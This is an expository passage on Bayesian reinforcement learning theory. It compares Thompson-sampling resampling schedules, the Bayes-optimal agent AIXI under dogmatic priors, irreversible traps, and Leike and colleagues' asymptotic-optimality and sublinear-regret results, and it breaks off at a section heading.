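Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed something similar. If a task is divided into trials, his agent draws one hypothesis at the start of each trial and follows the best policy for it until the trial ends. Otherwise it draws one every N steps, with N related to how many steps ahead the agent is likely to need to plan. Dearden and colleagues had earlier resampled as often as possible. Strens argued that keeping a hypothesis for longer makes exploration consistent, much as a person tests one idea consistently before trying another. He also noted that the time for which the agent keeps a hypothesis limits how long consistent exploration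 can last, and that this time "need not be constant". Ortega and Braun cite his paper but describe its method as drawing a new hypothesis at every step.

One of Strens's test problems resembles the A/B chain. Five states lie in a row, and one action moves the agent forward while the other returns it to the start for a reward of 2. Moving forward from the last state gives a reward of 10, and each action has the other's effect a fifth of the time. Strens's agent, which drew a new hypothesis whenever it was back at the start, collected an average total reward of 3,158 over its first 1,000 steps and 3,643 over steps 7,001 to 8,000. The best possible policy collects 3,677 per 1,000 steps. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action directly, stayed near 1,600 when combined with occasional random actions.

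In a maze with 264 states, the agent might never return to the start, so Strens also had it resample every 24 steps. It earned 750 in reward in the first 20,000 steps, against 1,508 for a method with hand-designed exploration, but was slightly ahead by the eighth period of 20,000 steps. He did not test his own method with resampling at every step, so we cannot tell from these results how much keeping each sample longer contributed.

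*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares the two schedules. An agent starts in the middle of a chain, N steps from each end. Only one end has a reward, and it is equally likely to be either. An agent that resamples at every step reaches an end within N steps with probability 2^(1−N), or 1 in 512 for N = 10. An agent that keeps one sample for a whole episode learns which end has the reward in its first episode. Without the time limit, a random walk would reach an end after N² steps on average, only 100 for N = 10, because a wrong move would set the agent back one step instead of making the end unreachable in that episode.

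In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), Osband, Van Roy and colleagues call this sustained effort deep exploration. A method explores deeply if it considers both what an action reveals immediately and how it affects later learning. Such a method may accept losses throughout a sequence of actions that reveals nothing until the end. Methods that only deviate at random from their best guess can need learning time that grows exponentially with the number of states. Osband and colleagues credit Kearns and Singh with showing in 2002 that learning in polynomial time requires exploration over many periods.

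### A chain that keeps growing

Ortega and Braun then make the task harder by letting k grow with time, as k = ⌈10√t⌉ (10√t rounded up). They don't say what happens to an attempt under way when k increases. The simplest reading is that a reward arrives at step t if the last k actions were all the correct letter. Before step 100, the required run is longer than the time elapsed. At step 100 it is exactly 100, which fits their statement that the optimal policy converges in 100 steps.

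So the Bayes-optimal agent knows its environment at step 100. If it picked the right letter, it earns a reward at every step from then on. If not, it switches letters and starts earning rewards at step 262, when its new run is 162 actions long.

For the agent that draws at every step, the chance that its first 100 actions are all A is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 7.9 × 10⁻³¹. The required run is 101 actions at steps 101 and 102 and 102 actions at steps 103 and 104, and each extra action halves the chance. Over all steps from 100 on, the chances add up to about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁰, or 4.7 × 10⁻³⁰ if we include runs of B, and the probability that the agent ever completes a required run cannot exceed this sum. Ortega and Braun considerably understate this when they write that such an agent "would not converge at all in most realizations".

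The sum is finite because k grows fast enough. Each value of k applies for only about k/50 steps, so the sum is roughly the total of (k/50) · 2^(−k) for k from 100 up, and 2^(−k) shrinks much faster than k/50 grows. In t tosses of a fair coin, the longest run is typically about log₂ t, so after a million steps the agent's longest run is about 20, but it needs a run of 10,000. If k grew only as log₂ t, the chance at step t would be roughly 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, and the agent would eventually succeed with probability 1, even though the chain would never stop changing.

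In their 2010 paper, Ortega and Braun noted that an agent knows neither which policy to test nor for how long, and so needs "a clever time-allocating strategy". Their answer was to require a minimum probability ξ of following the true policy at each step, but this is enough only for tests of a fixed length. Although ξ is ½ in the growing chain, about as high as one could hope for, the required run keeps getting longer and the probability of completing it shrinks too fast.

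### Intervals that double

The 2013 paper does not include a different schedule for the growing chain, but the effect of one is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent draws at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and follows each draw until the next. An interval that starts at step s lasts s steps and ends at step 2s − 1. It is long enough for a complete run if s ≥ 10√(2s − 1), which is true from s = 200 on.

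The first interval after that begins at step 256. By step 473 the agent has chosen the same letter 218 times in a row, which is the length required at that step. Whichever letter it drew, it can now tell from the result with certainty which environment it is in. It knows this by step 207 if its draws at steps 64 and 128 agreed. In the worst case, it has the wrong letter from step 256, keeps it until step 511, and then switches. Its rewards then begin at step 793, so it loses at most 693 rewards compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start.

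Other schedules also work, though less quickly:

| When the agent draws again | Result in the growing chain |
|---|---|
| At every step | Learns with probability below 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| After intervals of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | Learns with probability 1, typically after tens of thousands of steps |
| After ⌈10√t⌉ steps, where t is the step of the last draw | Learns with probability 1, usually within a few hundred steps |
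| After intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | Learns by step 473 at the latest |

If each interval is one step longer than the last, an interval around step t lasts only about 1.4√t steps, so the agent has to draw the same environment about eight times in a row, which takes 255 draws on average. The third schedule adapts Ortega and Braun's remedy. Its intervals are slightly too short, because k grows by about 50 while the agent is completing its run, but drawing the same environment twice in a row is enough, and each new draw has an even chance of matching the last.

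Several published methods change the interval between resamples over time. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) describes a 2017 rule that lets each interval exceed the previous one by at most one step. Its own method resamples with probability p at each step, and it shows that the average regret per step does not vanish if p is constant but can vanish if p falls over time. One might expect this from the growing chain, where a constant p again makes the chance of a long enough run without resampling shrink too fast, so the agent may never learn. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) suggests something like doubling the interval when the time the best policy needs is unknown, though its proof techniques do not give regret bounds for such intervals. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and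 colleagues, 2016) follows Strens in tying the interval to how far ahead the agent's discounting lets it look.

The doubling agent learns in Ortega and Braun's sense, because from step 512 at the latest it acts exactly as the true policy would, and its regret stays bounded. The agent that draws at every step almost certainly neither learns in this sense nor keeps its regret bounded. But if it discounts each step by a constant factor, it still counts as asymptotically optimal. The next possible reward moves so far into the future that its discounted value goes to zero under every policy, so the difference between the agent's value and the optimal value also goes to zero.

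The regret result also depends on whether we read the example as restarting the count after each reward. If it did, even a fully informed agent would earn only about √m/5 rewards in m steps, or 200 in a million, so every agent would have sublinear regret, including one that never learned anything. The agents would still identify their environment at the same times.

Long intervals do worse in other tasks. In the earlier game with two levers, where the agent gives the good environment a probability of ¼, an agent that draws before every pull loses 1.5 payoffs on average when the environment is good. With doubling intervals, it may stay on the left lever for thousands of pulls after an unlucky draw, and the average loss over the first million pulls is about 2,500 payoffs, though the loss still grows sublinearly. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018), which applies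 Thompson sampling to Atari games, also warns that an agent that samples too rarely loses the benefit of randomised exploration. It uses a sampling period close to the length of a typical game.

The growing chain is therefore not stationary, yet both the Bayes-optimal agent and a Thompson-sampling agent with a suitable resampling schedule learn to act optimally in it. An agent that resamples at every step does hopelessly badly even in the fixed chain with k = 100, which is stationary. So Ortega and Braun's example shows a fault in the schedule and does not support their claim that an agent can learn only from statistics that are stable over time.

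The agent does need to know how the chain changes. Strens claimed convergence only for stationary processes, since his agent estimates its environment by counting past transitions, and those counts become misleading when the environment changes. In the A/B chain, both hypotheses specify exactly how k grows. The agent is unsure only about which letter is correct, and the correct letter never changes. It can also tolerate mistakes, because rebuilding its run after a wrong letter at step t takes about 10√t steps, a share of the elapsed time that shrinks as t grows.

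## A choice that cannot be undone

An agent must open one of two doors at its first step. Behind one door it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, and behind the other it gets 0 forever. The doors look the same, and the agent cannot go back. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike credits this example to Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence and uses it to show that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment.

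### Every policy fails in one version

Call the two versions of the environment L and R, after the position of the good door. Let p be the probability that a policy opens the left door. The agent chooses before it has observed anything, so p is the same in both versions. An agent that knew the version would earn T in T steps. In version R, the policy earns T with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing, so its regret is pT. In version L, its regret is (1 − p)T. The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more.

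A policy with p = 0.3, for example, has a regret of 300 over 1,000 steps in version R and 700 in version L. Tossing a fair coin gives a regret of 500 in both, and no policy has a better worst case. The proof does not depend on how the agent arrives at p, so it covers both Bayesian and non-Bayesian agents, however much computation they use.

By other standards, the agent learns very quickly. It identifies the version from its first reward and predicts everything perfectly from then on. Even behind the wrong door, it is asymptotically optimal from its second step, like the agent that had jammed its machine.

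### Stable rules and no way back

The rules of this environment never change and the rewards behind each door are constant, so stability over time is not enough for low regret. The growing chain example showed that it isn't necessary either. After a wrong letter in that chain, the agent lost only the time it needed to build a new run, but here it can't undo a wrong choice of door, which affects all its later rewards.

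The doors lack recoverability, the condition that whatever the agent did before, the value it can still attain approaches what it could have attained by acting optimally from the start. Suppose that after each step behind the wrong door, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning to the doors. The rules are as stable as before. But an agent that chose wrongly now loses 1,000 rewards on average before it returns and opens the other door, however large T is, so its regret no longer grows in proportion to T.

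If the run lasts only 100 steps, the way back hardly helps, because the agent behind the wrong door still loses about 95 of the 100 rewards on average. Whether a mistake is recoverable in practice depends on how long recovery takes compared with the time over which the agent counts its rewards.

### Convergence theorems that assume a way back

Many standard convergence results do not apply to the two-door environment. Leike notes that algorithms for Markov decision processes typically rely on visiting every state several times, or even infinitely often, but here no run can visit both rooms, and every run visits the starting state exactly once.

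For an agent to visit every state infinitely often, it has to keep exploring, and the environment has to let it return to states it has left. The agent's designer can arrange the exploration but can't ensure that an unknown environment allows the return. A theorem that assumes infinitely many visits to every state therefore assumes much of what Ortega and Braun wanted from ergodicity.

Dividing the task into episodes has the same effect. If someone returns the agent to the doors every 100 steps, it loses at most 100 rewards in total, because it knows the right door from the second episode on. The episodic schedules in the previous section relied on such resets, which undo every mistake when an episode ends.

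Other guarantees avoid the difficulty by judging an agent only against what is still possible from its present state. "Probably approximately correct" algorithms limit the number of steps on which an agent does noticeably worse than the best policy would from that state. An agent behind the wrong door makes no further errors by this measure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, observe that their own definitions have the same defect, which they think is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

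### How the two agents choose a door

Suppose the prior gives version L a probability of 0.9. A Thompson-sampling agent then goes left with probability 0.9, while a Bayes-optimal agent always goes left.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of the wrong door, averaged over the prior | Regret over T steps in the worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal: always left | 10% | T |
| Thompson sampling: left with probability 0.9 | 18% | 0.9T |
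| Fair coin | 50% | 0.5T |

The three methods rank in opposite orders by average performance and by worst case. In Thompson's drug trials, random choice helped because a good drug could still be chosen after an unlucky start. Here the agent's first draw fixes its choice permanently, so the resampling schedule makes no difference, and random choice protects the agent only to the extent that its prior might be wrong.

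If the agent can also spend one step without reward reading a sign that truthfully names the good door, then reading it and choosing earns T − 1, while going left at once earns 0.9T on average. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore reads the sign whenever T is more than 10, and its regret is then 1 in both versions. The Thompson-sampling agent never reads the sign, because the best policy for whichever version it draws is to go straight through the good door. It still chooses the wrong door 18% of the time, so it loses 180 rewards on average over 1,000 steps.

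Choosing the wrong door is still irreversible with the sign there, so the environment is still not ergodic. But an agent can learn to act well in an environment that contains a trap if it can find out about the trap without entering it and plans to do so. A mentor who knows the doors could replace the sign. The linear-regret proof requires both an irreversible choice and a lack of safe information about it.

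### An agent that stops exploring

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, and more to those with shorter programs. Hutter conjectured that it would be asymptotically optimal, at least on average over time. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) refuted this for AIXI and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and any prior fixed in advance.

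The proof, as Leike presents it, starts with an environment that has a safe action, which gives a reward of ½ at every step, and an exploratory action, which leads into a long stretch without reward. If the agent enters this stretch at step t, it lasts until at most a fraction 1/t of the agent's discounted future remains.

Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often. Whenever it explored at step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which goes to zero. The agent's estimate of this value converges to the true value, so it would also go to zero at those steps. But because the environment is deterministic, its posterior probability never falls below its prior probability w, so the agent always estimates the value of taking the safe action forever to be at least w/2. A Bayes-optimal agent never chooses a policy it values less than an available alternative, so it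 must eventually stop exploring.

A second environment is identical up to that step, but in it the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. The agent makes the same observations in both environments, so it acts the same way in both. In the second, it receives ½ forever when it could have received 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

In the second environment, the agent could recover at any time by trying the exploratory action, which would earn it 1 from then on. It fails because the environment changes once, after the agent has stopped checking. Orseau's example is thus recoverable but not stable over time, and the opposite is true of the doors. A Bayes-optimal agent can fail in either case, although in Orseau's example it could in principle have learned.

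Non-Bayesian agents face this difficulty too. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under computable discounting, no deterministic policy's value converges to the optimal value in every deterministic computable environment. Their proof starts with an environment where one action gives a reward of ½ and the other gives none. An agent whose value converges to ½ must eventually stop making long, uninterrupted trials of the worthless action. A second environment looks the same to this agent, but one such trial would unlock a reward of 1 forever. Trying the apparently worthless action without interruption has a value of at least ¾ there, but the agent never gets more than ½.

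### A prior that keeps the agent on any policy

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky prior can do far more damage. For almost any behaviour, they constructed a prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI keeps to that behaviour.

The construction begins with any computable policy π and a small number ε, say 0.01. The version of the proof in Leike's thesis then pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent deviates, the twin gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior leaves each environment 1% of its old probability and moves the other 99% to its twin.

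As long as the agent follows π, an environment and its twin assign the same probability to every observation. The evidence can change how probable each pair is, but not the relative probability of the two environments within it. The agent's probability that a deviation would ruin it therefore stays at 99%.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and values scaled to the same range, a deviation is worth at most 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. If the agent expects more than 0.01 from continuing with π, the next action of π is the only optimal one, so the agent takes it.

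In the game with two levers, where the right lever is good with prior probability ¼, the Bayes-optimal agent tried that lever at once if four or more pulls remained. Under the dogmatic prior with π = "always pull left" and ε = 0.01, trying the right lever with 1,000 pulls remaining is worth about 6 payoffs, while staying on the left is worth 500. Staying on the left is worth more for any number of remaining pulls, so the agent never tries the right lever. If that lever is good and harmless, the agent loses half a payoff per pull forever.

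A Thompson-sampling agent with the same prior eventually tries the right lever. Before each pull, it draws "good and harmless" with probability 0.01 × ¼, or 1 in 400. If the right lever is in fact good and harmless, the agent first pulls left about 399 times on average, which loses it about 200 payoffs, and then plays perfectly. If the punishment is real, the agent still eventually draws "good and harmless", pulls right and never earns anything again, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps earning half a payoff per pull. Neither agent can find out whether the threat is real without risking all its future payoffs, which is the same problem as in the example of the two doors.

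Leike and Hutter give a similar example for prediction tasks. If the policy π predicts only every third bit correctly and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct bit, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π averages ⅓ per step, while random guessing would average ½.

### Judging an agent by its prior

One can defend the Bayes-optimal agent by arguing that nobody could have done better with the same beliefs. Regret compares the agent with one that already knew which door was good, a standard no agent without that knowledge can meet. Orseau's later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), takes this view of AIXI. It proves that AIXI can be suboptimal, but calls AIXI's behaviour "still the most rational one".

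A theorem by Leike and Hutter indirectly supports this defence: every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The theorem holds because, wherever two policies first choose different actions, some environment gives reward 1 forever after one choice and reward 0 forever after the other. So without weighting the environments, one cannot call even an absurd policy worse than a sensible one.

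Leike and Hutter stress the opposite danger, that an agent can be optimal under its prior and still be useless. They apply this to Legg–Hutter intelligence, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if its own prior is also used for scoring. But suppose the scoring prior gives a weight of 0.999 to a two-door environment in which AIXI's first action is the wrong one. Then AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy that begins with another action scores at least 0.999. Under a suitable prior, even a policy that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

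Prediction is much less sensitive to the prior than action is. The dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, which can permanently halve an acting agent's income, divides the probability of a harmless environment by 100. By the halving argument given earlier for deterministic sequences, this adds at most seven wrong predictions, however long the sequence.

Such priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. AIXI's prior depends on a universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. One could require that a short program translate between this language and some standard one. But Leike and Hutter calculate that, for the dogmatic prior, translation in one direction takes only about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. In the other direction, the program mainly has to describe π, ε and the standard language. They also point out that the requirement only moves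 the problem to choosing the standard language. In the forum discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant suggests that there may be "the right prior for me" even if there is no correct prior. The prior would then be something to find out about a person, who could still have a bad one.

Recent work has kept AIXI as an ideal despite these results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it a theoretical gold standard for a single agent and describes the dogmatic prior as a case in which it fails to converge to optimal behaviour. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence and treats its incomputability as the main difficulty. AIXI is the upper bound when the same prior defines both the agent and the measure of intelligence, but Leike and Hutter's objection concerns the case where the two priors differ.

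An agent has only its prior to go on when choosing between the doors, so it is reasonable to judge the choice by that prior. But almost any policy is nearly optimal under some prior, so we can infer little about how well an agent will do from the fact that it is Bayes-optimal unless we also have reason to trust its prior.

### When the prior stops mattering

The dogmatic prior works only if the agent values future rewards and believes in lasting punishments. An agent that counts only its next reward ignores later punishment. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a horizon of one step succeeds at prediction tasks.

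The other exception, which Hutter proved in 2005, depends on ergodicity. A Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal if its prior covers only ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and its effective horizon, the time over which future rewards matter to it, grows without limit. Leike explains that after any history, the agent could forget everything and explore from scratch. In an ergodic process, it can learn the environment to any given accuracy in a fixed number of steps, and these steps take up a share of the horizon that shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. Starting over is therefore nearly optimal in every environment in the class, and the Bayes-optimal policy must do at least as well on average over the posterior. Because the true environment always keeps some positive share of the posterior, the agent's shortfall there must also go to zero.

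The proof fails without a growing horizon. Suppose that in some ergodic environment, deviating from π leads to 50 steps without reward before the agent can return. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, only about 0.5% of the total value comes after those 50 steps, so the agent treats the deviation almost as a permanent trap. A dogmatic prior over such environments can keep the agent on π forever.

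Hutter's condition applies to every environment the agent considers possible. The machine with two harmless levers was itself ergodic, but the agent with the dogmatic prior still failed to learn on it because the prior gave 99% probability to machines with traps.

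## Thompson sampling in any countable class of environments

Hutter's theorem for the Bayes-optimal agent requires every environment in the prior to be ergodic. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved that a Thompson-sampling agent does not need this condition. The environments in their result may depend on the whole history, hide part of their state, change over time and contain traps. The environment class must include the true environment and be countable, meaning that its members can be listed one after another. The class of all computable environments is countable because every computer program is a finite string of symbols.

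Leike and colleagues showed that the value of the agent's policy converges in mean to the highest value still attainable from the history the agent has produced. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, the agent's regret is sublinear.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the reward at step t by a discount γₜ, fixed in advance, and the discounts add up to a finite total. Write Γₜ for the sum of all discounts from step t onwards. After a history h that ends just before step t, the value of a policy is

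V = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h].

Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Otherwise, every policy's value would go to zero as the discounts shrink, and every agent would count as asymptotically optimal.

The effective horizon Hₜ(ε) is the smallest number of steps k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is less than ε. With ε = 0.01, less than 1% of the remaining weight lies beyond it. How the horizon changes with the agent's age depends on the discount:

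| Discount at step t | Horizon at step 10,000 (ε = 0.01) | Horizon at step 1,000,000 (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 459 | 459 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | about 940 | about 9,200 |
| 1/t² | about 990,000 | about 99 million |

An agent that discounts rewards by 0.99ᵗ looks equally far ahead at every age. With e^(−√t)/√t, its horizon grows, but more slowly than its age. With 1/t², its horizon stays at about 99 times its age.

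The algorithm needs a sequence of numbers εₜ that falls to zero. At step t, the agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the optimal policy for that environment for Hₜ(εₜ) steps, and then draws again.

An example in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows why exploration has to last so long. One action always gives a small reward. The other gives no reward for a full effective horizon, and the agent learns only at the end whether it leads to a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. The path to this higher reward may open at any time, so an agent that completes only finitely many trials of the second action does badly in an environment where the path opens after the last trial.

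This schedule also works for the chain in which the required run of identical actions grows as 10√t. With the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the agent keeps each draw for about 2√t · ln(1/εₜ) steps. Once εₜ is well below e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, this period is longer than the required run, so every draw leads to a complete test.

### Why the value converges

The idea is easiest to see in deterministic environments. If the agent draws a hypothesis that overestimates what it can earn and follows that hypothesis's policy, the expected rewards do not come, and the hypothesis is refuted. A hypothesis that underestimates what the agent can earn may survive when the agent follows its policy, since the true environment may behave exactly as predicted under that policy. But the agent also keeps drawing the truth, or something close to it, and then earns more than the pessimistic hypothesis allows.

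Random rewards complicate this argument, because a low reward may be bad luck. Leike and colleagues therefore use a different proof, which starts from the posterior. Each posterior probability is a martingale under the agent's own mixture of hypotheses, so it converges with probability 1. The mixture gives the true environment positive weight, so the posterior also converges with probability 1 when the true environment generates the data. The limit for the true environment is above zero, by the supermartingale argument given earlier. After some time, therefore, a finite set of hypotheses that includes the truth holds nearly all the posterior probability, and each keeps at least some positive weight w.

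The next step uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which implies that the mixture's predictions about the agent's own future merge with those of the true environment. Leike and colleagues extend this to the individual hypotheses by showing that the posterior-weighted average distance between each hypothesis's predictions and the mixture's also goes to zero in mean. If the agent expected its surviving hypotheses to keep disagreeing about what it would observe, it would also have to expect some of them to lose weight, and the posterior could not settle.

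So far, the hypotheses need to agree only about what the agent actually does. But the agent might follow the policy that any surviving hypothesis recommends. Its horizon can extend past the next draw, so it follows one hypothesis's policy over the whole horizon if it draws that hypothesis twice in a row, which happens with probability at least w². If two hypotheses differed by d in the probability they gave to some event under that policy, they would therefore differ by at least w²·d about the agent's future. With w = 0.05, a difference of 0.1 about the policy becomes a difference of at least 0.00025 about the agent's future. Merging eventually rules out even differences this small, so the surviving hypotheses come to agree about one another's policies.

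Now let μ be the true environment and ρ the one the agent has drawn, and suppose that the value of either policy differs by at most c between the two. Then

best value in μ ≤ value of μ's policy in ρ + c ≤ value of ρ's policy in ρ + c ≤ value of ρ's policy in μ + 2c.

The middle step holds because ρ's policy is the best one in ρ. The agent therefore loses at most 2c by acting on its draw, and c goes to zero. This bound holds with a probability that approaches 1, and values lie between 0 and 1, so the expected loss also goes to zero.

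The proof does not require the agent to return to a state it has left, or the environment's statistics to stay the same. If learning to act optimally means asymptotic optimality in mean, Ortega and Braun's 2013 claim is therefore false on both readings. The theorem also does not require boundedness, consistency or a finite set of hypotheses. Its guarantee is weaker than that of the 2010 theorem, because the agent's actions need not converge to those of the true policy as long as they earn nearly as much reward.

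For the growing chain with the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the theorem rules out an agent whose runs never reach the required length. A run started at time t reaches the first reward after about 10√t steps, when e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the discount weight that remained at time t is left. An agent that never completed such a run would fall short of the optimal value by at least this much forever.

A Bayes-optimal agent has the same posterior and its predictions merge in the same way, but it need not follow the policies that are optimal in the other environments its posterior has not ruled out, as the example of the impatient agent with two levers showed. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) makes a similar comparison for bandits. The Gittins index policy may pull the best lever only finitely many times, and without discounting it can do much worse than Thompson sampling.

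The two kinds of agent can still behave very similarly. Some classes include the Bayesian mixture itself as an environment, and Leike and colleagues point out that a Thompson-sampling agent's prior can then give the mixture a probability arbitrarily close to 1. At 99%, the agent acts as a Bayes-optimal agent would after 99 draws in 100, and any exploration that a Bayes-optimal agent would leave out has to come from the remaining draws.

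### No rate, and mistakes that never stop

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. In the proof, the required accuracy depends on the smallest surviving weight w, which differs from run to run and which the agent cannot know in advance. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

Much more precise results are possible for bandits. According to *Thompson sampling* (2026), when the agent samples from normal distributions, the number of times it pulls an inferior lever typically follows the Lai–Robbins formula, a classic lower bound for good bandit algorithms. For a lever that is worse by one standard deviation, the formula gives about 28 pulls in the first million steps. Under other sampling schemes, the number of inferior pulls can grow arbitrarily slowly.

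Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward early on, even in a simple class. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one lever known to give a reward slightly below 1, say 0.995, and n unknown levers, of which one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. With n = 1,000 and a discount of 0.99 per step, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the known lever and loses 5 in reward over 1,000 steps. Under any hypothesis the Thompson-sampling agent draws, one of the unknown levers is best, so it tries about 500 of them before it finds the good one and loses about 500 in reward. It then loses nothing more, but because the Bayes-optimal agent loses only 0.005 per step, the Thompson-sampling agent needs about 100,000 steps to catch up.

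Convergence in mean also permits infinitely many mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step t with probability 1/t, independently each time. Its expected error goes to zero, but these probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 it makes infinitely many mistakes. In the first million steps it makes about 14 mistakes on average.

Leike and colleagues give an example of a Thompson-sampling agent that behaves this way. In the starting state, action β gives a reward of ½ and leaves the agent where it is, while action α gives no reward and moves it to a second state. From there, β returns it directly to the starting state, and α returns it by a detour that adds one more step without reward. This is the true environment. For each k, the class also contains an environment that is identical until step k, after which taking α twice in a row leads to higher rewards.

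Until the agent tries two α's after step k, it has no evidence against the environment in which the path opened at k. It therefore keeps a constant chance of drawing that environment, and eventually it does so and tests for the path by trying two α's. Each test rules out the environments in which the path would have opened by then, but none in which it opens later, so there are infinitely many tests. After the first α of each test, the best action in the true environment is to turn back, but the agent is still following its draw and takes the second α. Its policy then falls short of the best value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, which is 0.045 for a discount of γ = 0.9 per step. This happens infinitely often with probability 1, so the policy's value does not converge to the best value with probability 1.

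The tests become rare. With prior probabilities proportional to 1/k² and resampling intervals of roughly constant length, the wait for the next test is roughly proportional to the time step at which the last one occurred. An agent that resampled at every step would often turn back after the first α. Leike and colleagues expect that such an agent could achieve convergence with probability 1 under strong assumptions about the discount, though Leike writes in his thesis that resampling at every step is very inefficient in practice.

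Lattimore and Hutter's weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall over time goes to zero, so it also permits infinitely many mistakes if the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. Neither this property nor convergence in mean implies the other. Leike and colleagues leave open whether their agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Recoverability and sublinear regret

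Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, since even an agent behind the wrong one of the two doors counts as optimal. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues add a condition on the environment. Let V* be the highest value attainable from a given history. The environment is recoverable if

sup over all policies π of | E[V* after t steps of the optimal policy] − E[V* after t steps of π] | → 0 as t → ∞.

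An agent that acts as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy can expect almost as much value as one that has followed that policy from the start.

The difference is always zero in a bandit, where no action affects later opportunities, and always 1 in the two-door example. For environments between these extremes, it depends on the discount. Suppose that an agent can undo a certain mistake, but only by going 100 steps without reward. With the discount 0.99ᵗ, those steps account for 63% of the remaining weight at every time step, so the environment is not recoverable. With e^(−√t)/√t, they account for 39% at step 10,000 and 5% at step 1,000,000, and the share approaches zero. More generally, every weakly communicating decision process with finitely many states is recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit, even if the agent only partly observes the state.

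This condition is weaker than ergodicity, because the agent only needs to be able to get back by acting well.

The theorem on regret also places three conditions on the discount. It must always be positive, since the agent may act badly at steps with no weight. It must never increase, because the agent might otherwise accept large losses at steps that count for little. And the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, a single round of exploration could last for a fixed share of the agent's life, and the agent would keep starting new rounds. Of the three discounts in the table, 1/t² fails the last condition.

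If the environment is recoverable and the discount satisfies these conditions, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. To see why, we compare the agent with any other policy and let dₖ be the difference between their expected rewards at step k. Asymptotic optimality gives the agent nearly the highest value attainable from its own history. Recoverability ensures that this is nearly as high as the value attainable from the other policy's history. So for any ε > 0 there is a step t₀ after which the other policy's advantage in discounted future reward stays below ε.

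Regret is undiscounted, so the proof still has to remove the discount. It writes the plain sum of the dₖ as a weighted sum of discounted ones that start at different steps. All the weights are positive or zero because the discount never increases. This gives

regret after m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + [(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)] · Hₘ(ε).

Suppose ε = 0.01, t₀ = 10,000 and m = 1,000,000, with the discount e^(−√t)/√t. The three terms are about 10,000, 9,900 and 9,400, so the agent loses at most about 0.029 reward per step on average. As m grows, the first and last terms vanish as a share of m, and the bound on the average loss falls towards ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, regret is sublinear. Again the result gives no rate, because the proof does not bound t₀.

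Leike and colleagues call the recoverability assumption unavoidable, because without it an agent can fall into a trap and lose a fixed amount of reward at every later step. Even the policy that is optimal for the agent's own discount may then have linear regret. For example, suppose an agent makes one irreversible choice between a reward of 1 now with 0.4 at every later step, and nothing now with 0.9 at every later step. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first option is worth 1.4 and the second 0.9. An agent that knows these rewards takes the first option, and then gets 0.5 less at every later step than it would have with the second.

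A guarantee that covers every environment in a class needs some condition that excludes the two doors. But an agent can have sublinear regret in an environment that is not recoverable. In the growing chain, an agent that has chosen the wrong letter needs about 10√t steps to build a new run. With the discount e^(−√t)/√t, those steps carry 99.3% of the remaining weight at every age, so the chain is not recoverable. Yet the agent that doubled its resampling intervals never lost more than 693 rewards in it.

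If we choose a more far-sighted discount, with Γₜ = e^(−t^¼), the agent loses only 7.6% of the remaining value to a new run at step 1,000,000 and 0.25% at step 10¹². The same chain is then recoverable and the discount meets all three requirements, so by the theorem the Thompson-sampling agent has sublinear regret.

Only part of the 2013 claim holds for regret. The growing chain shows that low regret does not require temporal stability, but the ability to recover from initial mistakes is close to the condition that Leike and colleagues use.

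### Convergence with probability 1

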